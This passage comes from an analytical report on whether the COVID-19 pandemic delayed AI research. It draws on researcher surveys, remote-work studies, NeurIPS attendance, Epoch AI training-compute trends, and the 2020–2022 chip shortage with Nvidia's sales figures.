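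Even so, lost hours can't account for a delay of six months to a year in the output of AI papers. A field that lost 10 percent of its research time in April, and kept losing time at that rate, would take five years to fall six months behind. If the pandemic caused most of the delay, it must have made researchers' hours less productive or changed what they did with them.

### Did the missing projects slow AI research?

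Growth in conference submissions slowed sharply at the deadlines of late 2020 and 2021. Projects that were never started are a more likely explanation than lost working hours, because they could cause a large fall in papers after a delay. Machine-learning projects often lead to a paper within a year, so a lack of new projects in the spring and summer of 2020 would have reduced submissions at those deadlines.

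If submissions to NeurIPS had kept rising by the same number of papers each year as in 2019, there would have been about 11,400 in 2021. The actual number was 20 percent below that, and 31 percent below what steady percentage growth would have produced. A 36 percent fall in new projects would more than explain either shortfall if the missing projects would have led to as many papers as the ones that went ahead. That is doubtful, since people under pressure probably gave up their least promising ideas first.

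The 2022 figures are harder to explain this way. If scientists had gone back to starting projects at the normal rate in 2021, submissions in 2022 should have moved back towards the old path. Instead, they were 21 percent below the more cautious of the two trends, almost the same shortfall as the year before. Project starts may have stayed low during 2021, when many offices remained closed, but the January survey was too early to measure this.

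The surveyed scientists who did not work on COVID-19 submitted 15 percent fewer papers in 2020, while submissions to NeurIPS rose by 40 percent. The difference arose partly because machine learning was drawing in newcomers, whom a survey of established professors would miss. Gao and colleagues found a similar pattern in science as a whole, where the total number of papers unrelated to COVID-19 rose in 2020 even though experienced authors who did not write about the virus published slightly fewer each. A field whose growth depends on newcomers could keep expanding while its professors started fewer projects, but it would suffer later if fewer newcomers arrived.

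The weak growth of 2021 and 2022 also has other possible explanations, chiefly the end of the machine learning boom and a burst of early write-ups in 2020. Gao and colleagues suggest that publication numbers may have held up in 2020 partly because scientists wrote up existing research and returned to old projects they would otherwise have left alone. That would fit well with a loss of new projects, because scientists who are finishing old work have less time to start new work.

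### Whether the loss appeared in later papers

If scientists in most fields started fewer projects in 2020, total scientific output should have weakened a few years later. Rousseau, Garcia-Zorita and Sanz-Casado (2025), in *The long shadow of COVID-19*, looked for this in fourteen countries that publish heavily, using three large databases. Output peaked in 2021 and then generally declined over the next two years in most Western countries, as well as in Japan and Brazil. The decline remained when they left out biology and medicine, so the end of a wave of papers about the virus doesn't fully explain it. They think it plausible that researchers used the lockdowns to write up existing ideas and later ran short of them.

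Brazil's fall was especially steep. According to Pesquisa FAPESP's *Databases show that the number of articles published by scientists in Brazil*, Brazilian authors published 74,500 papers in 2022, 7.5 percent fewer than the year before. However, Brazil had been cutting its science budgets for years, and its output was already growing more slowly at the start of the pandemic.

China and India kept growing throughout, even though India had one of the world's largest outbreaks. The pandemic could still be the cause, because both countries were expanding their research systems quickly, and a loss of projects could have slowed that growth without turning it into a decline. Rousseau and colleagues say that they cannot fully explain the pattern and that doing so would take a broad survey of researchers and institutions.

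The wider decline supports a lagged effect, but the timing in AI was different. AI papers grew slowly in 2021 and early 2022, when publication output in the Western countries in the study was still at or near its peak, and submissions to machine-learning conferences were rising quickly again by 2023. Faster publication in machine learning could explain the earlier dip, and excitement about language models could explain the earlier recovery. Missing projects probably contributed to the slowdown in AI papers, but nobody has followed a group of AI researchers from the projects they started in 2020 to the papers they published later.

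### Why AI research could move home

A machine-learning researcher typically writes code on a laptop, sends it to a shared computing cluster and waits hours or days for the result. The cluster is often in another city, so it makes little difference whether the researcher works in an office or at home. Version-control software records every change to the code, so colleagues can work on the same program without meeting. Meta even planned a large new cluster remotely.

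The most detailed records of how much people worked at home come from *Work from Home and Productivity* (Gibbs, Mengel and Siemroth, 2023). It studied more than 10,000 skilled employees of a large Indian information-technology company, using personnel files and software that logged how they spent their time. After the switch to remote work in March 2020, employees worked longer hours but produced slightly less, so output per hour fell by 8 to 19 percent. They spent more time on meetings and coordination and had fewer long stretches of uninterrupted work.

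If hours stayed the same, a fall of that size lasting a year would mean losing between one and two and a half months of output. The employees avoided most of this loss by working longer hours, but the surveyed professors, on average, did not work longer. No group stayed in the office for comparison, so the result combines the effects of working from home with those of living through a pandemic. The company's staff also had targets from their managers, while AI researchers have more freedom over what to work on and when, though both need long periods of concentration.

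In *Hybrid working from home improves retention without damaging performance* (2024), Bloom, Han and Liang describe a randomised trial which suggests that working from home part of the time does little harm under calmer conditions. The trial covered 1,612 graduate employees of Trip.com, a Chinese travel company. Some could work from home two days a week, while the others stayed in the office full time. Hybrid work cut resignations by a third and had no measurable effect on performance reviews over the next two years or on the amount of code engineers wrote. Because the employees still met three days a week, the trial can't show what happens when offices close completely.

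A company that switches to remote work can keep up its output for a while but lose feedback between coworkers that matters later. In *The Power of Proximity to Coworkers* (2023), Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais studied software engineers at a large American company whose main campus had two buildings several blocks apart. While the offices were open, engineers who sat in the same building as all their teammates received 22 percent more written comments on their code than those with a teammate elsewhere. That advantage largely disappeared once everyone worked from home. But the engineers who sat together had also written less code, especially the senior ones, who spent time helping others.

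For an AI laboratory, this would mean that closing the office might raise output for some months but weaken the training of new staff. Researchers who joined in 2020 would have learned more slowly, and their work would have suffered a year or two later. The engineers' work closely resembles the coding side of AI research, but comments on code cover only a small part of what a new researcher has to learn.

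### Ideas and contacts over video

Video calls may also make it harder to come up with ideas. In *Virtual communication curbs creative idea generation* (2022), Brucks and Levav put 602 people into pairs, randomly assigned each pair to meet in person or over video, and asked them to think of creative uses for an everyday product. Pairs in the same room thought of about 17 ideas on average, and pairs on video about 15. In a second experiment, 1,490 engineers at a telecommunications company proposed new products, and those who met in person again did better. Eye-tracking in the laboratory showed that people on video spent more time looking at their partner and less time looking around the room, which Brucks and Levav think narrowed their thinking.

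When the pairs had to pick their best idea, those on video did no worse and possibly slightly better. Many AI researchers have more ideas than they have computing power to test, so their laboratories would lose little if a meeting produced two fewer ideas, as long as staff still chose well among the rest. The experiments also lasted an hour or less, and most of the pairs studied in the laboratory had no shared work to draw on, unlike a research team that has been together for years.

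Losing contact with people outside one's own team was probably more serious. Yang and colleagues measured this loss in *The effects of remote work on collaboration among information workers* (2022), using records of the emails, calls, messages and meetings of 61,182 Microsoft employees in the United States during the first half of 2020. Some of these employees had already worked from home before the pandemic, so the changes in their habits had other causes. Comparing them with the rest helped separate the effect of remote work from the pandemic's other effects.

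In a study of Microsoft employees, remote work made the company's networks more rigid. Employees spent about a quarter less of their collaboration time with people outside their usual groups, and they relied more on messages than on live conversation. The study did not measure what they produced, and it ended after only a few months. Still, its subjects resemble AI researchers more than those of most other studies do, since Microsoft develops AI and many of its employees are engineers. If the same happened inside AI laboratories, existing projects would have continued fairly normally while fewer new ones formed across teams. Gao and colleagues found a similar pattern among professors.

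In *Remote collaboration fuses fewer breakthrough ideas* (2023), Lin, Frey and Wu analysed 20 million research papers and 4 million patent applications from the past half-century, comparing teams in one city with teams spread over several. They treated a paper as disruptive if later papers tended to cite it without citing the work it built on. In every field and period they examined, spread-out teams were less likely to produce disruptive work. Members of these teams shared technical tasks more often than they shared the work of forming an idea and designing the research.

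This result covers scientific research, so in that respect it is closer to AI than the studies of office workers are. However, nobody assigned the teams at random, and groups that collaborate over long distances may choose different kinds of projects. In 2020, colleagues who knew each other well suddenly had to work apart, which is different from strangers in distant cities deciding to write a paper together. The finding is a reason to worry about years of remote work, but it gives no estimate of how many breakthroughs AI lost during the pandemic.

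### Robotics laboratories

Robotics depends on physical laboratories more than any other part of AI research, because someone must be in the room to repair a robot, reset an experiment or stop the machine before it breaks something. When universities closed their laboratories, many robotics groups could continue only in simulation. In the survey by Myers and colleagues, the closest guide to their losses is probably the 30 to 40 percent fall in research time for laboratory sciences, though robotics groups also do a lot of programming.

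The pandemic stopped some physical robotics work while simulated work continued. In the Subterranean Challenge, run by DARPA, the American defence department's research agency, teams built robots to explore tunnels, city basements and caves. DARPA cancelled the physical cave event planned for 2020 because of the pandemic but held the simulated version that November. Self-driving car companies were affected in a similar way. Waymo, for instance, took its cars off the road for about two months from March 2020 but kept testing its software in simulation.

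Simulation can't replace all of this work because robots that succeed in simulation often fail in the real world, where surfaces are slippery and sensors give faulty readings. A field that relied mainly on physical experiments would therefore have been far more exposed to the lockdowns than language modelling, where training needs no laboratory. Language models made the fastest progress in these years, so losses in robotics would barely show in most measures of AI progress.

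### Conferences without travel

Machine-learning conferences moved online within weeks of the first lockdowns. ICLR 2020, planned for Addis Ababa that April, was the first of the three main conferences to do so. None of the three met in person between NeurIPS 2019 in Vancouver and ICML in July 2022, a gap of more than two and a half years.

Attendance rose at first. The figures from NeurIPS's *Fact Sheet* (2023) show both the jump in 2020 and the slow return of travel:

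| Year | In person | Online | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 8,648 | – | 8,648 |
| 2019 | 13,000 | – | 13,000 |
| 2020 | – | 22,823 | 22,823 |
| 2021 | – | 17,091 | 17,091 |
| 2022 | 9,835 | 5,555 | 15,390 |
| 2023 | 13,307 | 3,075 | 16,382 |

The 76 percent rise in 2020 partly reflects unmet demand from earlier years. Tickets for the 2018 conference sold out within minutes, and in 2019 the organisers used a lottery. Going online removed the limit on places, the cost of flights and hotels, and the need for a visa. Canada had refused visas to many African researchers who wanted to attend in 2018 and 2019.

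But registering for an online conference takes less commitment than flying to one, and many people probably watched a few talks between other tasks. Attendance fell by a quarter in 2021, when the meeting was online again. After in-person attendance resumed, online registrations fell, by 45 percent in 2023 alone, even though travelling cost far more. This suggests that people who had the choice valued something recorded talks could not give them.

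Chance meetings are the most likely answer, and *A Field Experiment on Search Costs and the Formation of Scientific Collaborations* (Boudreau et al., 2017) provides experimental evidence that they lead to new collaborations. At Harvard Medical School, Boudreau and colleagues randomly assigned researchers interested in a grant to 90-minute sessions where they described their work to one another. Pairs who attended the same session were 75 percent more likely to apply together than pairs who did not, although all of them worked at the same institution and could have met at any time.

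The experiment studied medical researchers seeking a grant, whose situation differs from that of machine-learning researchers at a poster session, and most pairs never applied together, whether or not they had shared a room. Still, if an hour and a half in the same room can have such an effect, two and a half years without the main conferences in person probably prevented many AI collaborations. Online meetings would have made up for only some of them. The people who gained most from online access were often those who had never been able to attend before. Students who began their doctorates in 2020 and spent their first two years without meeting researchers from other universities probably lost the most.

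## The large models trained from 2020 to 2022

Training compute is a better measure of progress than paper counts for the few large models that did most to advance AI in these years. The published record for training compute fell about eight months behind its long-run trend by October 2021 and returned to it by March 2023. Part of the gap arose because companies published late, and the estimates are too rough to detect a delay of less than about six months.

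### How researchers estimate training compute

Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, keeps a public database of more than 3,500 machine-learning models. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues built the first version for *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022).

Some developers state how much compute they used. For the others, Epoch AI's *Estimation* describes two main methods of working it out. One multiplies the number of chips by the length of the training run, the peak speed of each chip and the share of that speed the run achieved. The share is typically 30 to 50 percent for large runs, because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or from each other. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) reports that in tests for that model, built by Microsoft and Nvidia, each chip performed 113 to 126 trillion operations a second,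 which is 36 to 40 percent of the chip's peak of 312 trillion.

The other method counts operations directly, and Epoch's researchers prefer it when they have the details. For most language models, the formula is:

training compute = 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens read in training

Parameters are the values that training adjusts, and tokens are words or pieces of words.

The two methods can give noticeably different answers. Google's PaLM, published in April 2022, has 540 billion parameters and was trained on about 780 billion tokens, so the formula gives 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. *What Language Model Architecture and Pretraining Objective Work Best for Zero-Shot Generalization?* (2022) reports that Google trained it on 6,144 TPU v4 chips for 1,200 hours and on 3,072 for another 336 hours. Each chip has a peak speed of 275 trillion operations a second. If the run achieved 30 percent of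 that speed, the total is again 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but at 50 percent it would be 4.2 × 10²⁴.

Sevilla and colleagues compared estimation methods on a few models and expected most of their figures to be accurate within a factor of about two. The current database has wider margins of error. Estimates labeled "confident" may be off by a factor of about 3 in either direction, those labeled "likely" by about 10, and those labeled "speculative" by about 30.

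Trend studies use only the models that Epoch's staff consider notable. The criteria in Epoch AI's *Inclusion* are a state-of-the-art result, more than 5,000 citations, over a million monthly users, a high training cost or historical importance, and staff can also add models at their discretion. An earlier analysis required only 1,000 citations. This selection suits a study of leading models, but it leaves out failed projects, including any model that a laboratory abandoned because of the lockdowns.

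### What the long-run trend could miss

Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of notable models grew by a factor of 4.1 a year from 2010 to May 2024, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3.7 to 4.6. For models published after February 2022, its estimate is 4.4 a year, with an interval of 1.5 to 11.8. Epoch AI concluded that the trend had held.

This is weaker evidence against a pandemic delay than it seems, because a one-off delay barely changes the slope of a line fitted to fourteen years of data. If the models were spread evenly over the period, a three-month delay in 2020 would reduce the fitted rate from 4.1 to about 4.0, and a one-year delay would reduce it to about 3.6, just outside the interval.

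The later estimate has the opposite problem of covering too short a period. The bottom of its interval is growth of about 1.5 times a year. If compute had grown at that rate after February 2022, it would have been 19 months behind the long-run trend by May 2024.

Newer figures are slightly higher. Epoch AI reports growth since 2010 of 4.4 times a year in the headline of its data page and 4.7 in the results table, without explaining the difference. For the largest language models, its *Trends in AI* gives 5 times a year since 2020, with a 90 percent interval of 4 to 6. That series has no data from before 2020 to compare with the pandemic years.

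### The record after GPT-3

The table shows five of the largest models of the period in order of publication. The compute figures and run lengths come from Epoch AI. The last column gives training dates where the developers stated them.

| Model | Published | Compute (10²³ FLOP) | Length of run | Compute per day (10²² FLOP) | When training ran |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | May 2020 | 3.1 | 15 days | 2.1 | – |
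| Megatron-Turing NLG (Microsoft, Nvidia) | October 2021 | 8.6 | 32 days | 2.7 | – |
| Gopher (DeepMind) | December 2021 | 6.3 | 38 days | 1.7 | November and December 2020 |
| PaLM (Google) | April 2022 | 25 | 64 days | 3.9 | – |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 210 | 95 days | 22 | Finished in August 2022 |

The record for training compute rose eightfold in the 22 months from GPT-3 to PaLM, a factor of 3.1 per year, and 68-fold in the 34 months from GPT-3 to GPT-4, a factor of 4.5 per year. Growth was slower than the long-run trend until early 2022 and much faster over the following year.

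The next table compares the record with a trend that starts at GPT-3 and grows 4.1 times a year.

| Model | Published | Compute relative to GPT-3 | Position relative to the trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jurassic-1-Jumbo (AI21 Labs) | August 2021 | 1.2 times | 13 months behind |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | October 2021 | 2.8 times | 8 months behind |
| ERNIE 3.0 Titan (Baidu) | December 2021 | 3.2 times | 9 months behind |
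| PaLM | April 2022 | 8 times | 4 months behind |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 68 times | 2 months ahead |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra (Google DeepMind) | December 2023 | 161 times | 1 month ahead |

For more than a year after GPT-3, nobody published a model trained with much more compute. But DeepMind finished training Gopher at the end of 2020, almost a year before publishing it. Gopher used twice as much compute as GPT-3, which put it only about a month behind the trend when it was trained. Counting Gopher from that date puts the slowdown in 2021 rather than 2020, because no model known to have been trained in the following months was much larger.

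The slack also ended sooner than it appears to in the table if we date models by when they finished training. GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, about nine months ahead of the trend if the estimate of its compute is right.

The table leaves out the database's figure for Google's FLAN (September 2021) because it is probably too high. The database lists 2.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which would put the record back on trend only 15 months after GPT-3. But FLAN is a further-trained version of a 137-billion-parameter model from Google's LaMDA family, and *LaMDA* (2022) gives 3.55 × 10²³ FLOP for the largest model in that family, less than a fifth as much. The database figure is perhaps too high because it assumes that the model was trained on its whole dataset.

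### Other explanations for the slack

The size of the gap depends on the baseline. Using only models published before GPT-3, Epoch AI found growth of 3.2 times a year for all notable models but 6.9 times for frontier models, which it defines as those among the ten largest when released. PaLM was less than a month late at the lower rate and nine months late at the higher rate. Even GPT-4 was seven months late at the higher rate.

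The higher rate is a poor guide to what would have happened without the pandemic, because the growth of frontier models had probably slowed before 2020. Epoch's researchers date the slowdown to about 2018, with an 80 percent interval from October 2016 to August 2019, and put growth after it at 4.2 times a year. They suggest that early deep-learning experiments used little of the available computing power, so developers could scale up quickly until models needed more than about 10²² FLOP, after which they had to build large dedicated clusters first. They are not confident in this explanation, but the dates make the pandemic an unlikely cause.

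Among the ten largest language models, growth slowed to about 5 times a year around June 2020, just after the first lockdowns, though the 90 percent interval for the date runs from April 2019 to December 2021. The institute's explanation is that language models had been much smaller than the largest game-playing systems and could grow unusually fast until they caught up, at about the time of GPT-3. This fits the later data better than a temporary pandemic disruption does, because growth should have sped up again after a disruption but stayed near 5 times a year until May 2024.

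Sevilla and colleagues considered why compute grew more slowly for the largest models than for the rest between 2016 and 2022. The possible causes they listed were the chip shortage, limited budgets, models that companies kept secret, and the difficulty of dividing one model among thousands of chips. That difficulty probably mattered a lot after GPT-3. A company that wanted to build a larger model had to find engineers who could write the software to do this, and mistakes were expensive. OpenAI found a bug in how it had prepared GPT-3's training data but could not afford to train the model again.

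Longer training runs also contributed to the growth in compute between GPT-3 and PaLM. Total compute rose eightfold, but compute per day less than doubled. By this calculation, longer runs account for about 70 percent of the growth on a logarithmic scale. In the broader trend for leading models, they account for about a third, based on the growth rates Epoch AI calculated for chip speed, number of chips and training time.

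A shortage of new processors could produce this pattern, since a team that can't get more chips can run the ones it has for longer. But GPT-3's run length is an estimate, and if the run took 30 days instead of 15, longer runs would explain only about a third of the growth in total compute from GPT-3 to PaLM. From PaLM to GPT-4, compute per day rose almost sixfold.

### The smallest delay the estimates can reveal

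With training compute growing by a factor of 4.1 a year, a three-month delay lowers it by a factor of about 1.4 (4.1^0.25). A twofold error in a single estimate equals about six months of growth. Given the database's own error margins, a delay would have to be much longer to be detectable in a single model.

| Possible error in the estimate | Equivalent months of growth |
|---|---|
| 2 times | 6 |
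| 3 times ("confident") | 9 |
| 10 times ("likely") | 20 |
| 31 times ("speculative") | 29 |

GPT-4 belongs in the last row. OpenAI did not disclose its training compute, so the estimate relies on second-hand reports about the hardware and the length of the run. If the estimate is off by up to a factor of 31 in either direction, the record could have grown anywhere from 1.3 to 15 times a year between GPT-3 and GPT-4. The true error is probably smaller, but the evidence that the record had caught up by March 2023 depends almost entirely on this estimate. Gemini 1.0 Ultra, from a different company, gives it some support.

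Individual estimates have also changed by far more than a factor of two. A 2021 analysis discussed by Sevilla and colleagues found that GPT-3 had used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing system from 2017, which suggested that growth had nearly stopped well before the pandemic. Epoch AI's current estimate for AlphaGo Zero is about 300 times lower than that comparison implies, so the apparent stall between 2017 and 2020 disappears.

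Averaging many models reduces these errors, but not enough to reveal a short delay. The table has about 140 notable models from April 2020 to the end of 2022, and a typical one is about 40 times larger or smaller than the average. With that much scatter, the average for the whole period would reveal only a delay longer than about five months, even if the earlier trend were known exactly.

The number of notable models is further but weak evidence of a slowdown in 2020. The table lists about 40 models from 2019, 30 from 2020 and 60 from each of the next two years. It lists 21 from April to December 2020, compared with the 28 or 29 expected at the 2019 pace, but a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

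### Measures of ability and efficiency

Compute is an input to AI progress, so a lockdown could have slowed progress without affecting compute, for instance if researchers had fewer good ideas about how to use their chips. A few measures of model capabilities span the period but include little data from it.

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and works out the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. Since 2019 this length has doubled about every seven months. At that rate, a three-month delay would make the task length a model can handle about a quarter shorter than expected.

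METR's original series has only two models from the pandemic years. GPT-3, from 2020, could do tasks that take a person about nine seconds, and GPT-3.5, from 2022, could do tasks of about half a minute. GPT-4 reached a few minutes in March 2023. Compared with the long-run trend, progress was slower from GPT-3 to GPT-3.5 and faster from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, much like the pattern in the compute record.

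Two data points can't establish a slowdown, and one of them, GPT-3.5, is hard to date. OpenAI offered an early version in March 2022 but released ChatGPT, which made the model famous, eight months later in November. METR also tested the older models years after their release, using versions that OpenAI still offered, which may have differed from the originals.

Developers also find ways to reach the same performance with less compute, which researchers call algorithmic progress. Epoch AI estimates that about two-thirds of the improvement in language models over the past decade came from larger scale and roughly a third from better methods and data. In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95 percent interval of 5 to 14 months.

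Ho and colleagues used more than 200 results on standard tests of how well a model predicts text. If the results were spread evenly over the years, about 50 would date from 2020 to 2022, far more than in METR's series. But the eight-month halving time is an average over the whole period. If halving had taken 14 months during those three years, algorithmic progress would have fallen about 15 months behind, and much of that delay might not show in the average. An earlier OpenAI estimate for image recognition ended in 2019, so it doesn't cover the pandemic.

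At least one large gain in efficiency came from work done during the pandemic. DeepMind trained more than 400 smaller models to find the best balance between model size and the amount of training text. It then trained Chinchilla, which was a quarter of Gopher's size, on more than four times as much text. Chinchilla outperformed Gopher with slightly less compute. The result was published in March 2022, less than two years after GPT-3, but nobody knows how soon DeepMind would have found it without the pandemic.

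### AlphaFold 2

DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 is probably the best-known AI result of the pandemic's first year. It predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. The main test in this field is CASP, a competition held every two years in which teams predict protein shapes that laboratories have measured but not yet published. Teams submitted their predictions for the fourteenth competition, CASP14, from the spring to the late summer of 2020.

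On 30 November, the organisers announced that AlphaFold 2 had a median score of 92.4 out of 100, a level they considered comparable to laboratory measurements. For the hardest proteins its median was 87, while the first AlphaFold had scored below 60 in 2018. DeepMind's film about the project shows team members hearing the news on a video call from their homes.

A hardware shortage posed little risk to AlphaFold 2. Its final training run took 11 days and used 3.0 × 10²¹ FLOP, about 1 percent of GPT-3's compute, according to Epoch AI. The project also didn't need its own laboratory, because the model learned from protein structures that biologists had measured over several decades and placed in a public archive.

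But AlphaFold 2 is only one example, and DeepMind had been working on the problem for years before the lockdowns. The competition's fixed date makes a delay even harder to detect. A team that lost three months would still have entered in 2020, with a slightly weaker system, and no one could tell from its score how much better the system could have been. DeepMind did not enter in 2022, so there is no later result to compare.

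### Training large models from home

Published accounts of large training runs suggest that remote work was rarely the main difficulty. Meta AI released the logbook of OPT-175B, a model about the size of GPT-3 that a small team trained between November 2021 and January 2022. Epoch AI lists 33 days of training, but the project took about two months because of repeated failures. The team had to restart the run by hand at least 35 times because of broken hardware alone. The entries are mostly about faulty machines and unstable training, which would have caused the same trouble in an office.

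The AI company Hugging Face coordinated BigScience, a project in which more than 1,000 researchers from many countries worked mainly online. They trained a language model called BLOOM on a French public supercomputer from 11 March to 6 July 2022. Training used 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP, slightly more compute than GPT-3 used. The run lasted 117 days, eight times the estimate for GPT-3, mainly because the team had only 384 chips.

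EleutherAI is the clearest case of a group unaffected by office closures, because it never had an office. Connor Leahy, Leo Gao and Sid Black started it on the chat platform Discord in July 2020, a few weeks after OpenAI presented GPT-3. They wanted to build a similar model that anyone could use, partly so that safety researchers outside the big companies could study it. By the end of the year, volunteers had released the Pile, a collection of more than 800 gigabytes of training text.

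In February 2022 EleutherAI published GPT-NeoX-20B, trained for about 90 days on chips provided by the cloud company CoreWeave. Training took 9.3 × 10²² FLOP, or 30 percent of GPT-3's compute. Lockdowns may have helped the group, since students and programmers stuck at home had more free time for a hobby project.

These accounts all come from projects that produced a model. A group that struggled to work together over video calls in 2020 may have given up before it had anything to publish. The teams at OpenAI and Google that trained the largest models have also published much less about how they worked. The logbooks begin when training begins, but the surveys of scientists found the largest losses earlier, when researchers decide which projects to start.

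## Chip supply and the building of AI clusters

Between GPT-3 and PaLM, developers increased training compute mostly by running their chips for longer. A worldwide chip shortage, which began in 2020 and did not fully end until 2023, may have left them little choice. However, the shortage was worst for cheap chips made with old technology, while AI training depends on expensive chips made with the newest. Buyers of AI processors also faced long waits in 2021, but sales grew so fast that a delay of a few months would be hard to see in the sales figures.

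### How the shortage developed

Chip manufacturers were already struggling before the pandemic to buy machines for making older types of chip and simple components such as capacitors, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Results from Semiconductor Supply Chain Request for Information* (2022). Demand was also growing, partly because electric cars contain many chips.

Lockdowns in early 2020 closed some chip factories and disrupted shipping. Carmakers expected sales to collapse and cancelled many of their chip orders. People stuck at home bought computers and game consoles, and computer sales in the last quarter of 2020 were 26 percent higher than a year earlier. Chipmakers gave the capacity freed by the cancelled orders to electronics companies. When car sales recovered sooner than expected, carmakers tried to renew their orders, but the factories were fully booked.

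By February 2021 buyers were waiting about 15 weeks for chips. Broadcom, which makes chips for network equipment, had a lead time of 22 weeks that April, up from 12 weeks in February 2020. Some buyers who feared running out ordered more than they needed, which made the queue longer.

In February 2021 a winter storm reduced supply further by cutting power to three chip plants in Austin, Texas. A month later, a fire damaged a Japanese factory owned by Renesas, which supplies about 30 percent of the world's microcontrollers for cars. Renesas expected to need at least 100 days to return to normal production.

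Chipmakers could not raise output quickly, because a chip takes about three months to make and a new factory usually takes two years or more to build. Existing factories ran at over 90 percent of capacity from the second quarter of 2020 through 2021, which is very high for machines that need regular maintenance. The industry's trade association forecast nearly $150 billion of investment in 2021, when annual investment had never before exceeded $115 billion. But the Department of Commerce expected none of the new capacity before the second half of 2022.

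In September 2021 the department asked companies about their chip supplies, and more than 150 responded. The median buyer's stock had fallen from 40 days' worth in 2019 to less than five days. With so little in reserve, an American factory might have to stop work if an overseas supplier closed for two or three weeks.

That figure makes the shortage look more widespread than it was. It covers only the 160 components that companies found hardest to buy, according to Electronic Design's *U.S. Warns Chip Shortage to Last Into Late 2022 as Inventories Dip*. The U.S. Department of Commerce used the results to argue for $52 billion in spending on American chip production, so it had a reason to publicise the most alarming numbers.

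### Older chips and AI processors

The U.S. Department of Commerce found the worst shortages in mature-node chips, which use older manufacturing technology. Chipmakers label each generation of technology, or node, with a length in nanometres (nm), and smaller numbers mean newer technology. The scarce chips included microcontrollers at nodes from 40 to 250 nm and analog chips that manage electrical power. Carmakers rely on both, and in 2021 they built nearly 8 million fewer cars than expected, according to the department.

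The main AI training chip of these years was Nvidia's A100, a graphics processing unit (GPU) made on the 7 nm lines of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's leading-edge chips. Car chips come from different lines, so a shortage of microcontrollers did not directly reduce the number of A100s that TSMC could make. The boom in home electronics was a greater threat, because TSMC's 7 nm lines also produced the main processors for the consoles that Sony and Microsoft launched in November 2020.

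Besides GPUs, an AI cluster needs many cheaper parts, such as power-management chips, network switches and optical links, and one missing part can hold up a whole machine. Large processors for laptops and data centres also sit on packaging substrates, small layered boards that connect them to the rest of the computer. Substrates were already hard to get before 2020, and companies in the Commerce survey named packaging as another bottleneck. So AI companies may have had to wait for hardware even when TSMC delivered their processors on time.

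### Delays at the chipmakers

ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the most advanced machines for printing circuits onto silicon. It had expected sales of €3.1 to €3.3 billion in the first quarter of 2020 but reported €2.4 billion, after the outbreak interfered with its suppliers and shipments. Most of the missing sales came later that year, and its 2020 sales were about 18 percent higher than in 2019. In January 2022 a fire at its Berlin plant damaged an area that made parts for its most advanced machines, though ASML expected little effect on its output for the year.

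Samsung owned one of the three Austin plants that lost power in 2021, and the shutdown delayed its chip supply by several months. But the plant made older chips than those used to train large AI models.

TSMC's shipments grew from the equivalent of about 10.1 million 12-inch wafers (the silicon discs that chips are cut from) in 2019 to 12.4 million in 2020 and 14.2 million in 2021. Growth slowed from 23 percent in 2020 to 15 percent in 2021, as one would expect if its factories were full. AI processors accounted for only a small part of this output, so the totals don't show whether Nvidia got as many wafers as it wanted.

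The launch dates of Nvidia's chips show no clear delay either. PC Perspective's *NVIDIA Introduces 7nm Ampere A100 Tensor Core GPU* (2020) gives 10 May 2017 as the announcement date of the V100, the A100's predecessor. Nvidia (2020) announced the A100 on 14 May 2020, three years later. The hardware seller Exxact (2020) wrote that the pandemic had delayed the announcement, because Nvidia moved its spring conference online. But the chip was already in full production and shipping to customers when Nvidia announced it, so the delay probably affected publicity more than supply.

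Nvidia announced the next chip, the H100, in March 2022, only 22 months after the A100. Production increased later that year. However, Nvidia's launches are too irregular to reveal a delay of a few months. The V100, for instance, came 13 months after its predecessor.

### What Nvidia's sales show

Nvidia's data-centre business sells most of the GPUs used for AI training, and also sells network equipment and chips for other uses. Nvidia's fiscal year ends in late January, so fiscal 2021 is roughly calendar year 2020. The figures come from Nvidia's *Form 8-K* (2021), its *CFO Commentary on Fourth Quarter and Fiscal 2022 Results* and its annual report for fiscal 2023 (Nvidia, 2023).

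| Fiscal year | Year ended | Data-centre revenue | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | January 2020 | $2.98 billion | – |
| 2021 | January 2021 | $6.70 billion | 124% |
| 2022 | January 2022 | $10.61 billion | 58% |
| 2023 | January 2023 | $15.01 billion | 41% |

Some of the growth in the first year came from Nvidia's April 2020 acquisition of Mellanox, which makes network equipment. Mellanox brought in 10 percent of Nvidia's total revenue that fiscal year. If all of that counted as data-centre revenue, the rest of the data-centre business grew by about 69 percent.

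Nvidia's 58 percent sales growth doesn't show that AI companies got all the chips they wanted. During a shortage, a company sells whatever it can make, and its revenue doesn't include orders it can't fill. Revenue also depends on prices, which sellers can raise when chips are scarce.

If sales in fiscal 2022 would have grown by 69 percent again with unlimited supply, then by the delay formula the shortage set them back about six weeks. If they would have doubled, the delay was four months. Growth before the pandemic doesn't help to choose between these cases, because data-centre revenue had hardly grown in fiscal 2020.

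Nvidia's commitments to its suppliers are better evidence that supply was tight. They rose from $2.54 billion in January 2021 to $9.00 billion a year later, which the company attributed to longer lead times. The commitments equaled about four months of Nvidia's cost of goods sold at the first date and ten months at the second. Nvidia later reported that lead times for some products had sometimes exceeded a year. In February 2022 its chief financial officer, Colette Kress, still spoke of supply constraints but expected supply to improve every quarter, according to RCR Wireless News' *Nvidia reports record Q4, FY21 revenue on strong data center growth*.

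These figures cover all of Nvidia, and the shortage was probably worse for its gaming products. In February 2021 the company said that strong worldwide demand had limited capacity and components "particularly in Gaming". Samsung made most of Nvidia's gaming GPUs of that generation, while TSMC made the A100, so the waits for the two kinds of chip could have been quite different.

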